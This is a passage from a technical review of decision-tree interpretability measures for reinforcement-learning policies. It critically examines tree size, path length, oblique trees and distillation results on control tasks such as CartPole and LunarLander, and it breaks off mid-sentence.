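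The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the outcome. In the worst case, the path length therefore described a tree that disagreed with the network about one time in five. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) argued that perfect fidelity would be undesirable, because the network should be free to depart from the tree in cases that a small tree handles badly. They also conceded that there may be no small tree with, say, 95% fidelity. Letting the network depart from the tree makes sense if accuracy is the aim, but whenever it does, a person who steps through the tree will mispredict the network's output.

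The 2017 paper's evidence about readers is one sepsis specialist's opinion of the trees and some comments from collaborators on HIV. The specialist found the ventilator tree sensible because its tests all concerned breathing, such as respiration rate and blood oxygen. The tree for death in hospital looked wrong because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data, which is a benefit of having a tree to read. However, the strange rule may have been in the tree and not in the network. Death in hospital had the lowest fidelity of the outcomes, 0.81, although Wu and colleagues measured this on a smaller network than the one behind the specialist's tree.

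The 2019 paper also addresses complexity that an average can hide. In an intensive-care unit with surgical and cardiac patients, the overall average path length can be low even when the rule for one group is very complicated. Wu and colleagues let experts define such groups in advance, fitted a tree to the network in each, and penalised only the group with the longest average path. Penalising the sum of the groups' average path lengths worked badly in a toy problem, because training could lower it by giving every case in one group the same answer.

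### Tree size as a score since 2025

Recent reinforcement learning papers use tree size as a score without the training penalty. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) computed average path lengths for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and surfaces for oxygen. In their system, NEXUS, a few written rules choose a skill, such as fighting or surfacing, and a separate neural network carries out each skill. A decision took an average of 23.56 checks in NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose every action, and 3 or 2.5 in two versions of NEXUS.

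Emunds and colleagues state that these numbers cover only the rules, not the networks below them, and they leave a user study for future work. The two NEXUS scores show how misleading a partial count can be, because the less transparent version has the better score. In the version that scores 3, the rules alone determine the skill. In the version that scores 2.5, several rules can apply at once and a neural network then chooses among the skills they allow, so the researchers call its choice "only partially interpretable".

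Wu and colleagues report a more extreme example in an appendix table, from a speech task in which the model decides whether a sound is a stop consonant such as "b" or "g". A hidden Markov model with 50 states, an older kind of statistical model, has an average path length of 63.8 on this task. They also combined such a model with a recurrent network and scored only the network's contribution, because they considered the Markov model already interpretable. Under the strongest penalty, the network contributed nothing and the combination scored 0, although the Markov model was making all the predictions. Nearly the same predictor therefore scores 63.8 or 0, depending on whether the score includes the Markov model.

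There is also no agreed limit below which a tree counts as readable. Wu and colleagues called trees with path lengths up to 25 small enough to work through by hand. Emunds and colleagues refer to the old psychological estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. They give NUDGE's value of 23.56 as an example of excessive complexity, though it falls within Wu and colleagues' limit. Neither group tested its limit on readers.

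Leaf counts depend heavily on when the fitting stops. Ringer and Tokic capped their trees at 1,024 leaves, and the CartPole tree grew far larger than the task requires because the limit allowed it. They then pruned it to six leaves with the same performance, keeping each change only if the return stayed high enough. They suspect that a larger tree can be easier to read than a smaller one if its tests use more understandable variables. The comparison between trees and networks can also depend on the measure. Kohler and colleagues found that trees looked more interpretable by inference time, but networks could look more interpretable by program size.

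The score also depends on the algorithm used to fit the tree. The standard algorithm is greedy, choosing at each step the test that best separates the actions. For example, a policy might push right when angle and angular velocity have the same sign, and left otherwise. A tree with four leaves represents this policy exactly. But if the states are evenly spread, no first test separates the actions, because on each side of any threshold the policy pushes right in half the states and left in the other half. The greedy algorithm's first test then depends on chance variation in the sample, and it can produce a tree with more than four leaves.

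Repeated runs can therefore give different trees for the same policy. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, repeatedly trained trees to imitate one hand-written policy for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. The weights in the trees' tests differed by 0.50 on average between two imitators, compared with 0.92 between an imitator and a random tree. In CartPole the figures were 0.21 and 0.90. Ding and colleagues concluded that such trees are unsuitable for explaining the original policy. Wu and colleagues got more consistent trees with a strong penalty, under which seven of ten runs on an artificial task produced trees of identical structure. With a weak penalty the trees varied widely. This is probably because the strong penalty makes the network itself almost a tree, which leaves little room for the fitted trees to differ. Distillation usually starts from policies trained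 without such a penalty.

### A straight boundary that needs fifty leaves

Even a perfect fitting algorithm would leave a deeper problem. Ding and colleagues quote a hand-written rule for CartPole that pushes right if $3\theta+\dot\theta>0$ and left otherwise, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\dot\theta$ its angular velocity. In suitable units, the rule is "push right if angle plus angular velocity is positive", and its boundary is one straight line.

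If both variables run from −1 to 1, rescaling them to $u=(\theta+1)/2$ and $w=(\dot\theta+1)/2$ makes the states fill a unit square. The rule becomes $u+w>1$, and its boundary is the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right corner. A tree that tests one variable at a time can cut the square into $k$ vertical strips of width $1/k$ and use one threshold on $w$ in each.

Within a strip the diagonal falls by $1/k$. The best threshold lies halfway down this fall. It misclassifies two right triangles, one on each side of the point where the threshold crosses the diagonal. Their legs are $1/(2k)$ long, so each has area $1/(8k^2)$. With two triangles in each of $k$ strips, the misclassified area is

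$$k \times 2 \times \frac{1}{8k^2} = \frac{1}{4k}.$$

An error of 1% therefore takes 25 strips. Each strip has a leaf above its threshold and a leaf below, which makes 50 leaves.

No other arrangement does better. In any tree with $n$ leaves, each leaf is a rectangle with one action. Let $\ell_i$ be the horizontal distance the diagonal covers inside leaf $i$, so that these distances add up to 1. Leaf $i$ contains a triangle of area $\ell_i^2/2$ on each side of the diagonal, and its single action is wrong on one of them. The total error is therefore at least $\sum_i \ell_i^2/2$. This sum is smallest when every $\ell_i$ equals $1/n$, which gives $1/(2n)$, or 1% for 50 leaves.

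Adding the sum $s=u+w$ to the list of variables does not change the policy or its boundary, but the tree now needs only one test, $s>1$, and two leaves to imitate the policy without errors.

The difference looks smaller when measured by average path length. A balanced tree takes 4.7 tests on average to find the right one of 25 strips, and the threshold adds one, so the score is 5.7 instead of 1. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes 500 leaves but raises the average path length only to about 9. The number of variables in the sum matters more. With three variables, the strips become a grid of columns, and the tree needs about a thousand leaves to bring the error down to 1%.

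Something similar happens with real data. On the speech task, Wu and colleagues also scored logistic regression, which has 27 parameters and a flat boundary in 26 dimensions. Its average path length was 23.5, so by this measure it is slightly more complex than one of their tree-regularized recurrent networks, which scored 22.7 with 23,100 parameters and a similar AUC.

Ding and colleagues built small oblique trees for CartPole that reached the maximum return of 500 and agreed with the original policy in about 94% of states. When they kept only the variable with the largest weight in each test, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, and the return fell to about 40. This exaggerates the harm from single-variable tests, because the researchers did not refit the trees. Ringer and Tokic's six-leaf tree uses single-variable tests and still balances the pole. It needs far fewer than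 50 leaves because keeping the pole upright does not require matching the diagonal in 99% of states. The size of the tree therefore also depends on how closely we want it to match the policy.

### Which changes of variable alter the score

Rescaling a single variable doesn't change the tree scores, as long as the new scale preserves or reverses the order of the values. If $g$ is an increasing function, the same states pass the tests $\theta>c$ and $g(\theta)>g(c)$, so every tree in the old variable has a counterpart in the new one with the same leaves, paths and mistakes. The scores are the same whether we measure an angle in degrees or radians, or a blood value on a linear or logarithmic scale. In this respect tree size is a better measure than boundary length, which changes with the units.

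Mixing variables, by contrast, can simplify the tree for one policy and complicate it for another, and no choice of axes suits every policy. If we replace $\theta$ and $\dot\theta$ by their sum $p$ and difference $q$ (a 45-degree rotation, apart from scale), the diagonal rule becomes the single test $p>0$. But the simple rule "push right if $\theta>0$" becomes $p+q>0$ and now needs the staircase.

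The effect also occurs with ordinary variables. In MountainCar the velocity equals the current position minus the previous one, so we could describe the state by two successive positions without losing information. The velocity rule then becomes "push right if the current position is greater than the previous one", whose boundary is again a diagonal. The car moves by at most 0.07 per step, so all possible states lie in a narrow band around this diagonal, where the staircase makes its mistakes. By the same argument as above, a tree needs about 640 leaves to get 99% of these states right, whereas a tree that uses position and velocity gets all of them right with two leaves.

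The table compares the measures. The tree rows refer to the smallest tree that reproduces a policy on a given set of states.

| Measure | New units for one variable | Logarithm of one variable | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decision regions | same | same | same |
| Boundary length | changes | changes | same |
| Leaves, single-variable tests | same | same | changes |
| Leaves, oblique tests | same | changes | same |

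A leaf count depends on how the programmer encodes the state, although Ringer and Tokic are right that it does not depend on how the programmer writes the tree.

### Oblique trees and networks rewritten as trees

An oblique tree keeps the same number of leaves under rotation, but the leaf count doesn't reflect how complicated its tests are. With the 35 measurements in the sepsis data, a single oblique test can require 35 multiplications, yet it adds no more to the leaf count than "is the respiration rate above 20?". A measure of simplicity would at least have to count the weights as well.

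Oblique tests also make the distinction between trees and networks much less clear. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, showed that any neural network can be rewritten as an equivalent decision tree. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for ReLU networks, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) turns the idea into an algorithm for policies. Unlike a tree fitted to examples, the resulting tree matches the network on every input.

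The construction goes through the network layer by layer. A first-layer unit is on when a weighted sum of the state variables is positive, which the tree can check with an oblique test. Once we know which first-layer units are on, the input to each second-layer unit is also a weighted sum of the state variables, so we can test it in the same way. After the last layer, each action's score is also a weighted sum of the state variables, and a few more tests find the highest score.

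Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, give an example with two inputs, one hidden unit and three actions. If we read the second input as the velocity $v$ of the MountainCar car, the hidden unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$, and the scores for left, nothing and right are 0.001, 0 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$. The tree first tests whether the hidden unit is on ($v>0$). If it is off, the tree chooses left. If it is on, the tree tests whether right scores higher than left ($v>0.001$). The tree therefore has three leaves, which choose left for $v \le 0$, left for $0 < v \le 0.001$, and right for $v > 0.001$. The policy has only one boundary, at 0.001, so two leaves are enough, and the tree has a third only because the hidden unit switches on at 0.

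Trees for larger networks have many more such leaves, because a network with $M$ units has up to $2^M$ combinations of on and off units, and a naive construction gives each combination its own branch. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) used this growth in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* to build networks in which $M$ units represent an oblique tree with $2^M$ leaves, so ten units represent 1,024 leaves and thirty represent more than a billion.

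Many combinations never occur, and Chang and colleagues save space by leaving them out. They prove that the number of nodes in their tree grows no faster than

$$2^{m}\prod_{l}\frac{N_l^{\,n}}{n!},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $m$ the number of actions and $N_l$ the number of units in hidden layer $l$. For a given task and number of layers this is a polynomial in the width of the network, but the exponent is $n$ times the number of hidden layers. If a network has two hidden layers and we double the width of both, the bound grows by a factor of 16 in MountainCar, with its two state variables, and by 256 in CartPole, with its four. Chang and colleagues converted all their controllers for these two tasks in less than a minute each. For bigger networks, *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* names finding and storing all the pieces as a challenge.

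The size of the rewritten tree, like the number of linear regions, is a poor measure of the policy because extra hidden units can increase it without changing any action. Since every ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree, being a tree cannot by itself make a policy interpretable. Anyone who prefers trees must mean small trees with readable tests, and has to say which tests count as readable.

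### Whether the user's own variables settle the matter

A defender of the tree score can reply that it should depend on the choice of variables, because readers' understanding does. The sepsis specialist thinks in terms of respiration rates and oxygen levels. A variable equal to 0.7 times one minus 0.7 times the other would mean nothing to a doctor, and a score that treated both descriptions alike would miss a real difference. On this view, the score's dependence on axes does not make premise 2 fail, because the reader's own variables determine the axes.

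This answers the rotation example well but does not cover the diagonal. Someone who sees an angle and an angular velocity can add them, and checking whether the sum is positive is much easier than working through 50 leaves. The score models a reader who can compare a number with a threshold but cannot add two numbers. We therefore need to fix the operations that count as a single step as well as the variables, and the operations allowed in single-variable trees are a poor guess at what people find easy.

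Users also give the tree extra variables. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a network that balances a pole with a continuously adjustable force. They added a variable called pole urgency, the angle plus a constant times the angular velocity, so that a single test could produce a diagonal boundary. Their tree had a maximum depth of seven and kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. They credit the new variable with keeping the tree shallow. A tree of depth seven can still have 128 leaves, though. Even an ideal variable could not reduce this tree to two leaves, because each leaf applies one fixed force while the network varies its force smoothly.

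Pole urgency is familiar to control engineers because a standard controller reacts to an error and its rate of change in the same way. Other readers have to learn a formula first, and the score does not account for that extra work. Naming an intermediate result can help as pole urgency does. Ding and colleagues found that a hand-written policy for LunarLander first computes two quantities, roughly how much to turn and how much to hover, and then uses them to choose an action. An ordinary tree for this policy repeats the same groups of tests on different branches.

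If the score doesn't penalize new variables, any policy can get a perfect one. We could add the network's chosen action to the list of variables, and every policy with two actions would then have a tree with one test and two leaves. The conditions in NEXUS are a much milder case. "Enemy close by" counts as one check, although code has to compute it from the positions of objects on the screen.

The reply therefore holds only if someone fixes the list of variables and the permitted tests before fitting any trees, and counts anything introduced later as added complexity. Under those conditions, a MountainCar tree with two leaves can meaningfully be called simpler than one with 340. But a path length of 3 over Seaquest conditions cannot be compared directly with a depth of 7 over angles and urgencies, even when the reader understands every variable, which is not always the case.

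## Trees and networks compared on control tasks

Benchmark control tasks come with a fixed list of state variables, so researchers can give trees and networks the same inputs and compare their size and return. On the smallest tasks, trees with a handful of tests match the return of networks with thousands of parameters. On simulated robots and video games, trees often get much lower returns than the networks they imitate.

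### The tasks

The classic control tasks are small mechanical problems such as MountainCar and CartPole. In the MuJoCo tasks, a policy sets the motor torques of a simulated robot. In object-based Atari games, the policy receives the positions of objects on the screen instead of the pixels. A task counts as solved when the average return reaches a set value. These values in the table come from *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) for the first five tasks and from Kohler and colleagues for the rest.

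| Task | Aim | State variables | Actions | Solved at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | keep a pole upright on a cart | 4 | 2 pushes | 475 |
| MountainCar | drive out of a valley | 2 | 3 pushes | −110 |
| Acrobot | swing up a two-part arm | 6 | 3 torques | −100 |
| Pendulum | swing up a rod and hold it | 3 | any torque in a range | no official value |
| LunarLander | land on a pad | 8 | 4 engine commands | 200 |
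| Swimmer | swim forward | 8 | 2 motors | 300 |
| HalfCheetah | run forward | 17 | 6 motors | 3,000 |
| Walker2d | walk forward | 17 | 6 motors | 2,000 |
| Pong | win rallies | 20 | 6 commands | 14 |
| Space Invaders | shoot invaders | 188 | 6 commands | 680 |
| Seaquest | shoot, rescue and surface | 180 | 18 commands | 2,000 |

The choice of threshold can determine whether a tree counts as a success. For Pendulum, Engelhardt and colleagues chose −170, Ringer and Tokic chose −200, and Kohler and colleagues chose −400. Ringer and Tokic's distilled Pendulum tree averaged −207, which meets only Kohler and colleagues' threshold. Kohler and colleagues also lowered some robot thresholds they found too strict; Hopper's, for example, went from 3,800 to 2,000. Their table swaps the values for the two versions of MountainCar, so it gives 90 for the version in which every step subtracts a point and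 no return can be positive.

Small tasks dominate this literature partly because readers can interpret their variables. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, avoided image-based tasks because a test on a single pixel is meaningless to a reader. Researchers can also plot the decision boundaries for some small tasks. Pendulum's three variables are the sine and cosine of one angle and its angular velocity, so a two-dimensional plot of angle and angular velocity shows the whole policy.

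Control tasks are also attractive because people already know good, simple solutions to them. LunarLander's engines are either on or off because, according to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, control theory shows that it is optimal to fire them at full throttle or not at all. The foundation, which maintains the task, also supplies a hand-written landing program.

A task with a known simple solution is a weak test of whether simple policies are good enough in general. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) distilled networks into trees at most two tests deep on a version of CartPole that ends after 200 steps. A typical tree tested only the pole's angular velocity and kept the pole up for 185 steps on average. The best tree also tested the angle and reached the full 200. Engelhardt and colleagues solved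 Acrobot with one comparison on one of its six variables. In *BASIL*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025) claim "full interpretability" for their lists of if-then rules after testing them on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot. These three tasks can show that a method finds short rules where they exist, but not how long the rules would be on other tasks.

### Forty thousand distilled policies

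Kohler and colleagues made the largest comparison, with 16 tasks. They took trained networks from a public collection and distilled them into four classes of student: linear policies, trees with single-variable tests, oblique trees and small networks. The trees had five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes, and the networks had two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. They repeated this with different amounts of data and kinds of imitation, producing about 35,000 policies for classic control, 5,000 for robots and 400 for Atari games.

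One kind of imitation, Q-DAgger, gives each state $s$ the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the long-run value of following the teacher from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first. The weight is large where the worst action would be costly and close to zero where all actions are about equally good. The student can therefore ignore parts of the teacher's boundary that are only noise. Q-DAgger needs a teacher that estimates $Q$, which rules out networks trained with PPO.

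The students almost always matched their teachers on classic control. On the robot tasks and Atari games, the average student fell short of its teacher, even with the best kind of imitation. Networks tended to earn the highest returns on classic control, and trees on the Atari games.

Kohler and colleagues rewrote policies as plain Python programs, a step they call "unfolding". They used each program's inference time, the seconds it takes to choose an action, as a proxy for the work of tracing one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy.

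Counting operations for LunarLander shows why the two measures can rank policies differently. A balanced tree with 128 leaves contains 127 comparisons and uses seven of them per decision. A network with two hidden layers of four units contains $8\times4+4\times4+4\times4=64$ multiplications and uses all of them for every decision. The network is the shorter program, but the tree performs far fewer operations per decision. In Kohler and colleagues' measurements, some networks likewise had smaller programs than trees with similar numbers of parameters.

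Kohler and colleagues kept the best policy of each class for each task and ran it for 100 new episodes to study the trade-off between simplicity and return. A network gave the best trade-off on LunarLander by both measures, and a tree did on Pong. Simplicity and performance did not conflict on Pong, because only policies above a minimum level of simplicity solved the game. They suggest that simplicity can act as regularization, which helps a policy generalize.

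The LunarLander result favours unusually small networks. The largest student network for this task has 484 parameters, about a tenth as many as a standard LunarLander policy network. The result also depends on how well the researchers could fit each class. They fitted their oblique trees with the default version of CART, a greedy algorithm that tests one variable at a time, and do not explain how they obtained tests on weighted sums. Engelhardt and colleagues had already solved LunarLander with an oblique tree that needs at most 16 multiplications per decision, while even the smallest student network needs 28. A better algorithm for fitting trees might therefore have changed the winner.

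No student solved Seaquest. Kohler and colleagues attribute this to the game's 180 state variables and support the explanation with a statistical model that predicts the two proxy measures from task properties. The number of state variables accounted for 81% of the model's predictive importance for inference time and 36% for program size.

Part of this relationship holds by construction, because a linear policy makes one multiplication per variable and action. It therefore needs 6 in MountainCar and 3,240 in Seaquest, regardless of the task's difficulty. Seaquest also differs from the small tasks in having 18 actions and several competing goals, and the students' trees had at most 128 nodes. The failure shows that these students were too simple or poorly fitted, but not which feature of the game was responsible.

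### Whether user studies validate the proxies

Kohler and colleagues argue that their proxies are valid because they lead to the same conclusions as earlier user studies. In those studies, people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations, and their ratings of models in the same class varied with size. Inference time also ranks trees as more interpretable than networks, and both proxies separate small models from large ones.

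This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies concern classifiers, such as those that predict protein function. Someone reading a classifier wants to understand one answer, while a policy acts hundreds of times in an episode. Kohler and colleagues recognized this difference and repeated the analysis with inference time summed over whole episodes. The trade-offs stayed the same, but the analysis still involved no readers.

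The comparison also could hardly have failed, because either ranking would have counted as agreement. The user studies ranked trees above networks, but Kohler and colleagues had cited Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. When program size sometimes ranked networks above trees, they counted this as a success. They unfolded the policies partly because timings of the original software contradicted the user studies. A measure that researchers adjust until it agrees with known results needs to be tested against new ones. Their remaining check compares the proxies with the time a computer takes to verify networks, which is another computed number.

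A real test would give people unfolded policies and see whether their speed and accuracy follow inference time and program size. Inference time probably understates the advantage of trees, because a processor multiplies 0.969 by −0.47 almost as quickly as it compares two numbers, while most people find the multiplication much harder. Program size changes with features unrelated to the policy's complexity. Replacing `s[1]` with `velocity` makes a program longer but easier to read, and printing each weight to fifteen decimals instead of three makes it longer without changing what a reader has to understand.

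Ringer and Tokic rely on the user studies more heavily. They restrict their method to trees because, they write, human-subject studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. They cite two works for this, neither of which is a study of people reading policies. One is an essay in which Lipton concludes that no class of model is interpretable in itself. The other is a 2014 position paper in which Freitas discusses trees, rules, tables, nearest neighbours and Bayesian networks as classifiers and warns against judging comprehensibility by model size alone.

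### Pruning a tree while measuring its return

Before any pruning, Ringer and Tokic's distilled trees, with up to 1,024 leaves each, had these average returns:

| Task | Network | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
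| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees' returns are close to their teachers' on most of the small tasks, but 44% lower on HalfCheetah and 54% lower on Walker2d. The HalfCheetah tree still meets Kohler and colleagues' threshold of 3,000 for solving the task, so a tree can count as solving a task while performing much worse than its teacher. Ringer and Tokic attribute the losses to the limit on the number of leaves, and the number of possible motor settings supports this. Each leaf stands for one fixed setting of six motors, and even three levels per motor give $3^6=729$ settings. The Swimmer tree, which controls only two motors, lost nothing.

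On LunarLander, the tree did much better than the network it imitated. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the network was overfitted. Alternatively, the network, trained with PPO, may have chosen its actions partly at random, and fitting a tree to its most common choices may have removed the randomness.

Their most successful pruning method counts how often each node is visited during episodes and removes the least visited ones in batches. After each removal it runs the tree again. It keeps the change only if the new return $R_i$ satisfies

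$$R_i \ge \min\big(\max(R_{i-1}-\Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_0-\Delta\big),$$

where $R_0$ is the return of the original tree, $\Delta$ is the loss allowed per round and $\Phi$ is a floor. Suppose we allow a loss of 5% per round for the CartPole tree and set the floor at 80% of its original return. The first pruned tree must then score at least 464. If it scores 470, the next may score 446, and later ones may go down to 390. No single step costs much, but the final tree can be a fifth worse than the original. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix is looser still, because it takes the lower of the two limits where the formula takes the higher, which removes the floor.

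Running the tree matters because a rarely visited node can still be important. A branch used to keep a pole from falling may be reached only once in an episode and still determine how long the episode lasts. Methods that pruned by depth or by the mix of actions at a node did worse on most tasks.

This process produced the six-leaf CartPole tree, but six leaves is not the minimum. Vos and Verwer needed only four, and Kohler, Akrour and Preux's best tree has three. On most tasks, the return changed little as the tree shrank, then fell sharply below a certain size. In Acrobot, some pruned trees did better than the original.

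LunarLanderContinuous, in which the policy sets the engine power instead of switching engines on and off, had a much less orderly curve:

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

A tree with 32 leaves solves the task, while one with 121 leaves fails by a wide margin. If each score is an average over 100 episodes, as in Kohler and colleagues' benchmark, the standard errors are about 9 and 16 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 70-point gap. The gap between the trees with 32 and 31 leaves is less certain. The best score in a long series of trees tends to be partly due to chance, so a fair comparison needs new episodes after the tree is chosen.

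The number of leaves is therefore an unreliable guide to return, and Ringer and Tokic themselves doubt it as a measure of interpretability. They also provide a record of the pruning, which lists each accepted change with its measured effect on return. A reader can use it to check whether a deleted branch mattered. The record does not make the surviving branches easier to understand, and one that starts with 1,024 leaves gives the reader much more to examine than the final tree does.

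### Landing with three tests

Engelhardt and colleagues showed in 2023 how small a successful policy can be when the tests are oblique. Their LunarLander tree has depth two, with three tests and four leaves. Each test has eight weights and a threshold, and each leaf has an action, so the tree has $3\times9+4=31$ parameters. They compare this with 9,797 parameters in the network it imitates, but about half of those belong to a second network that estimates values during training. The part that chooses actions has 4,996 parameters, about 160 times as many as the tree.

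Oblique trees fitted to the network's own episodes failed to solve LunarLander at every depth up to ten. These trees had the usual weakness of behaviour cloning, so Engelhardt and colleagues switched to a procedure close to DAgger. In each round they fitted ten trees and took 1,000 new states from the episodes of the tree with the highest return. This improved the results, mostly in the first few rounds.

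With the same procedure, trees with single-variable tests still failed at every depth up to ten. They may have failed because the task needs slanted boundaries, but their failure does not prove that such trees cannot land. Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree, with up to 1,024 leaves and no stated limit on depth, scored 233 on average. Their 32-leaf tree solved the continuous version.

For MountainCar, Engelhardt and colleagues found an oblique tree that has a single test, $0.3072x - 34.55v \le -0.1461$, and a return of −107. Its boundary is the line $v=0.0089x+0.0042$, which stays within 0.01 of $v=0$, the boundary of the hand-written velocity rule. The network's map has extra patches of "do nothing" and "push right" in places its episodes never reach. Engelhardt and colleagues say that the simpler trees do slightly better than the network because they generalize better. Their figures support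 this for the continuous version of the task, where a tree with one test scored 94.2 and the network 93.5. In the ordinary version, the network scored −101, better than the trees on the same maps, which scored −104 and −107.

A tree with few parameters can still be hard to read. The CartPole tree applies one rule to the cart's position $x$ and velocity $v$ and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$:

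$$4.904x - 0.1829v + 19.1497\theta + 1.5203\omega \le -0.0003.$$

Engelhardt and colleagues concede that people find such rules difficult to interpret, since a sum of a position, an angle and two speeds has no direct physical meaning. Although the rule had only seven parameters, they had to find out what it depended on by changing each weight in turn and measuring the return. The angle mattered most, and setting the weight on the cart's velocity to zero made no difference. The sizes of the weights were consistent with this result, but in many other nodes the largest weight did not belong to the most important variable.

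They also tracked how far the state was from each boundary during an episode. While the lander descends, the state stays close to the boundaries of all three tests, so the weighted sums are too near their thresholds for a rough mental estimate to show which side the state is on. A reader would have to do the arithmetic precisely at almost every step, even though the whole policy fits on three lines.

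Return also doesn't measure the motor wear that such switching causes. A tree and a network can both keep the pole up for every step even though one wears out the motor much faster. Al-Tamari and Kadour note that their pole-balancing tree pushes one way and then the other, so the pole keeps swinging within a small range, whereas the network holds it still. They therefore propose measuring the largest swing and how often the force changes sign.

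Engelhardt and colleagues assumed that simple structure and few parameters would make their trees interpretable. This inference from simplicity to interpretability needs testing, but they did not test the trees with people.

### Why not train trees directly?

All of these trees imitate a network, and a good imitation is not necessarily the best small tree for the task. *SPOT* (2025) therefore argues for optimizing the tree's return directly. Kohler, Akrour and Preux give the example of a two-by-two grid with the goal at the bottom right, where every action taken in the goal cell earns a reward. A tree with one test can represent an optimal policy, which moves right in the left-hand cells and down in the others. All actions are equally good in the goal cell, so a learned teacher may choose "left" there. The teacher then uses three actions, but a tree with one test has only two leaves, so it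 cannot copy the teacher exactly. Trees that imitated this teacher often missed the optimum, but when the teacher broke ties at random, one imitation method almost always found it.

Direct training has its own difficulty, which Kohler, Akrour and Preux studied in the method of Topin and colleagues. At each step, the learner either acts or tests a condition such as "$x$ is at most 1". It receives the results of its tests since the last action, but not the state itself, so its tests and actions form a tree. Each test earns a reward $\zeta$, and a higher $\zeta$ favors longer paths.

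Before the first question, all four cells look the same to the learner. The estimated value of "move down" is therefore an average over the cells, weighted by how often the learner is in each. When the learner's behaviour changes, these frequencies change, and so does the value it is trying to learn. This is a case of partial observability, in which the best action depends on information the learner lacks. Finding the best deterministic policy that uses only the current observation is NP-hard in general.

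For the four cells, with $\zeta=0.5$ and future rewards discounted by $\gamma=0.99$ per step, the values of three policies are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{always move down:}\quad & \frac{1+\gamma}{4(1-\gamma)} \approx 49.8\\
\text{ask questions forever:}\quad & \frac{\zeta}{1-\gamma} = 50\\
\text{ask once, then move:}\quad & \frac{4\zeta+\gamma+2\gamma^3+\gamma^5}{4(1-\gamma^2)} \approx 73.9
\end{aligned}$$

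The tree with one test is clearly best, but Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found it in only 3% of runs. The same algorithm found the optimal policy in 50% of runs when it could see the state. Most of the failed runs ended with a policy that repeats one action. When the four cells were replaced with a classification problem, in which actions don't influence which case comes next, the algorithms consistently found the best tree. This suggests that partial observability caused the difficulty.

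The results for CartPole were similar. With the best settings, direct training produced trees with an average return of 139 out of 200. A few runs did much better, and the best tree scored 175, but the most common results were trees that always pushed the same way or repeated the same test forever. Imitation reliably produced good trees. Kohler, Akrour and Preux advise researchers to stop trying to overcome the partial observability and instead use imitation, or trees with a structure fixed in advance and tests that a gradient method can adjust.

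Other direct methods do not hide the state from the learner. Vos and Verwer's method repeatedly fits a new tree that moves the current action probabilities in the direction that should raise the return. They compared it with VIPER, which imitates a network trained by Q-learning, on 17 tasks with at most 16 leaves per tree. Neither method was better overall. In a three-dimensional navigation task, the Q-learning network scored 0, so its imitator also scored 0, while the directly trained tree scored 49. On Pendulum, the imitator did better, scoring −207 against −628 for the directly trained tree.

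*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes another such method, SYMPOL. Its trees have a maximum depth of seven and average 50.5 nodes, or about 26 leaves, after pruning. SYMPOL earned significantly higher rewards than other tree methods on several tasks, including LunarLander, but according to the thesis it may not be ideal for tasks that model physical relationships. Trees can therefore be trained directly, but their size must still be chosen, and single-variable tests are still poorly suited to physical quantities that act together.

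### From small tasks to larger ones

The number of state variables poorly predicts how large a tree must be. In CartPoleSwingup the pole starts hanging below the cart, so the policy has to swing it up before balancing it. The task has five state variables, only one more than CartPole, because it replaces the angle with its sine and cosine. Vos and Verwer needed four leaves for CartPole and between 64 and 128 for the swing-up. Engelhardt and colleagues' oblique trees had 7 parameters for CartPole and 890 for the swing-up, and their single-variable trees did not solve the swing-up at any depth up to ten. The cart and pole are the same in both tasks, but the swing-up policy has to act differently in different phases of the movement.

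Vos and Verwer say that even a 29-node tree for the swing-up task may be too large to interpret completely, but they could still read parts of it. When the cart is far to the left, the tree moves it back to the right unless the pole is about to fall, and the branch for the far right is nearly a mirror image. Trees of this size may let people check what the policy does in particular situations even when they can't follow all of it.

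Mathematics offers one encouraging result for larger problems. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that every maze with $k$ box-shaped obstacles in $d$ dimensions has an optimal policy in the form of an oblique tree of depth

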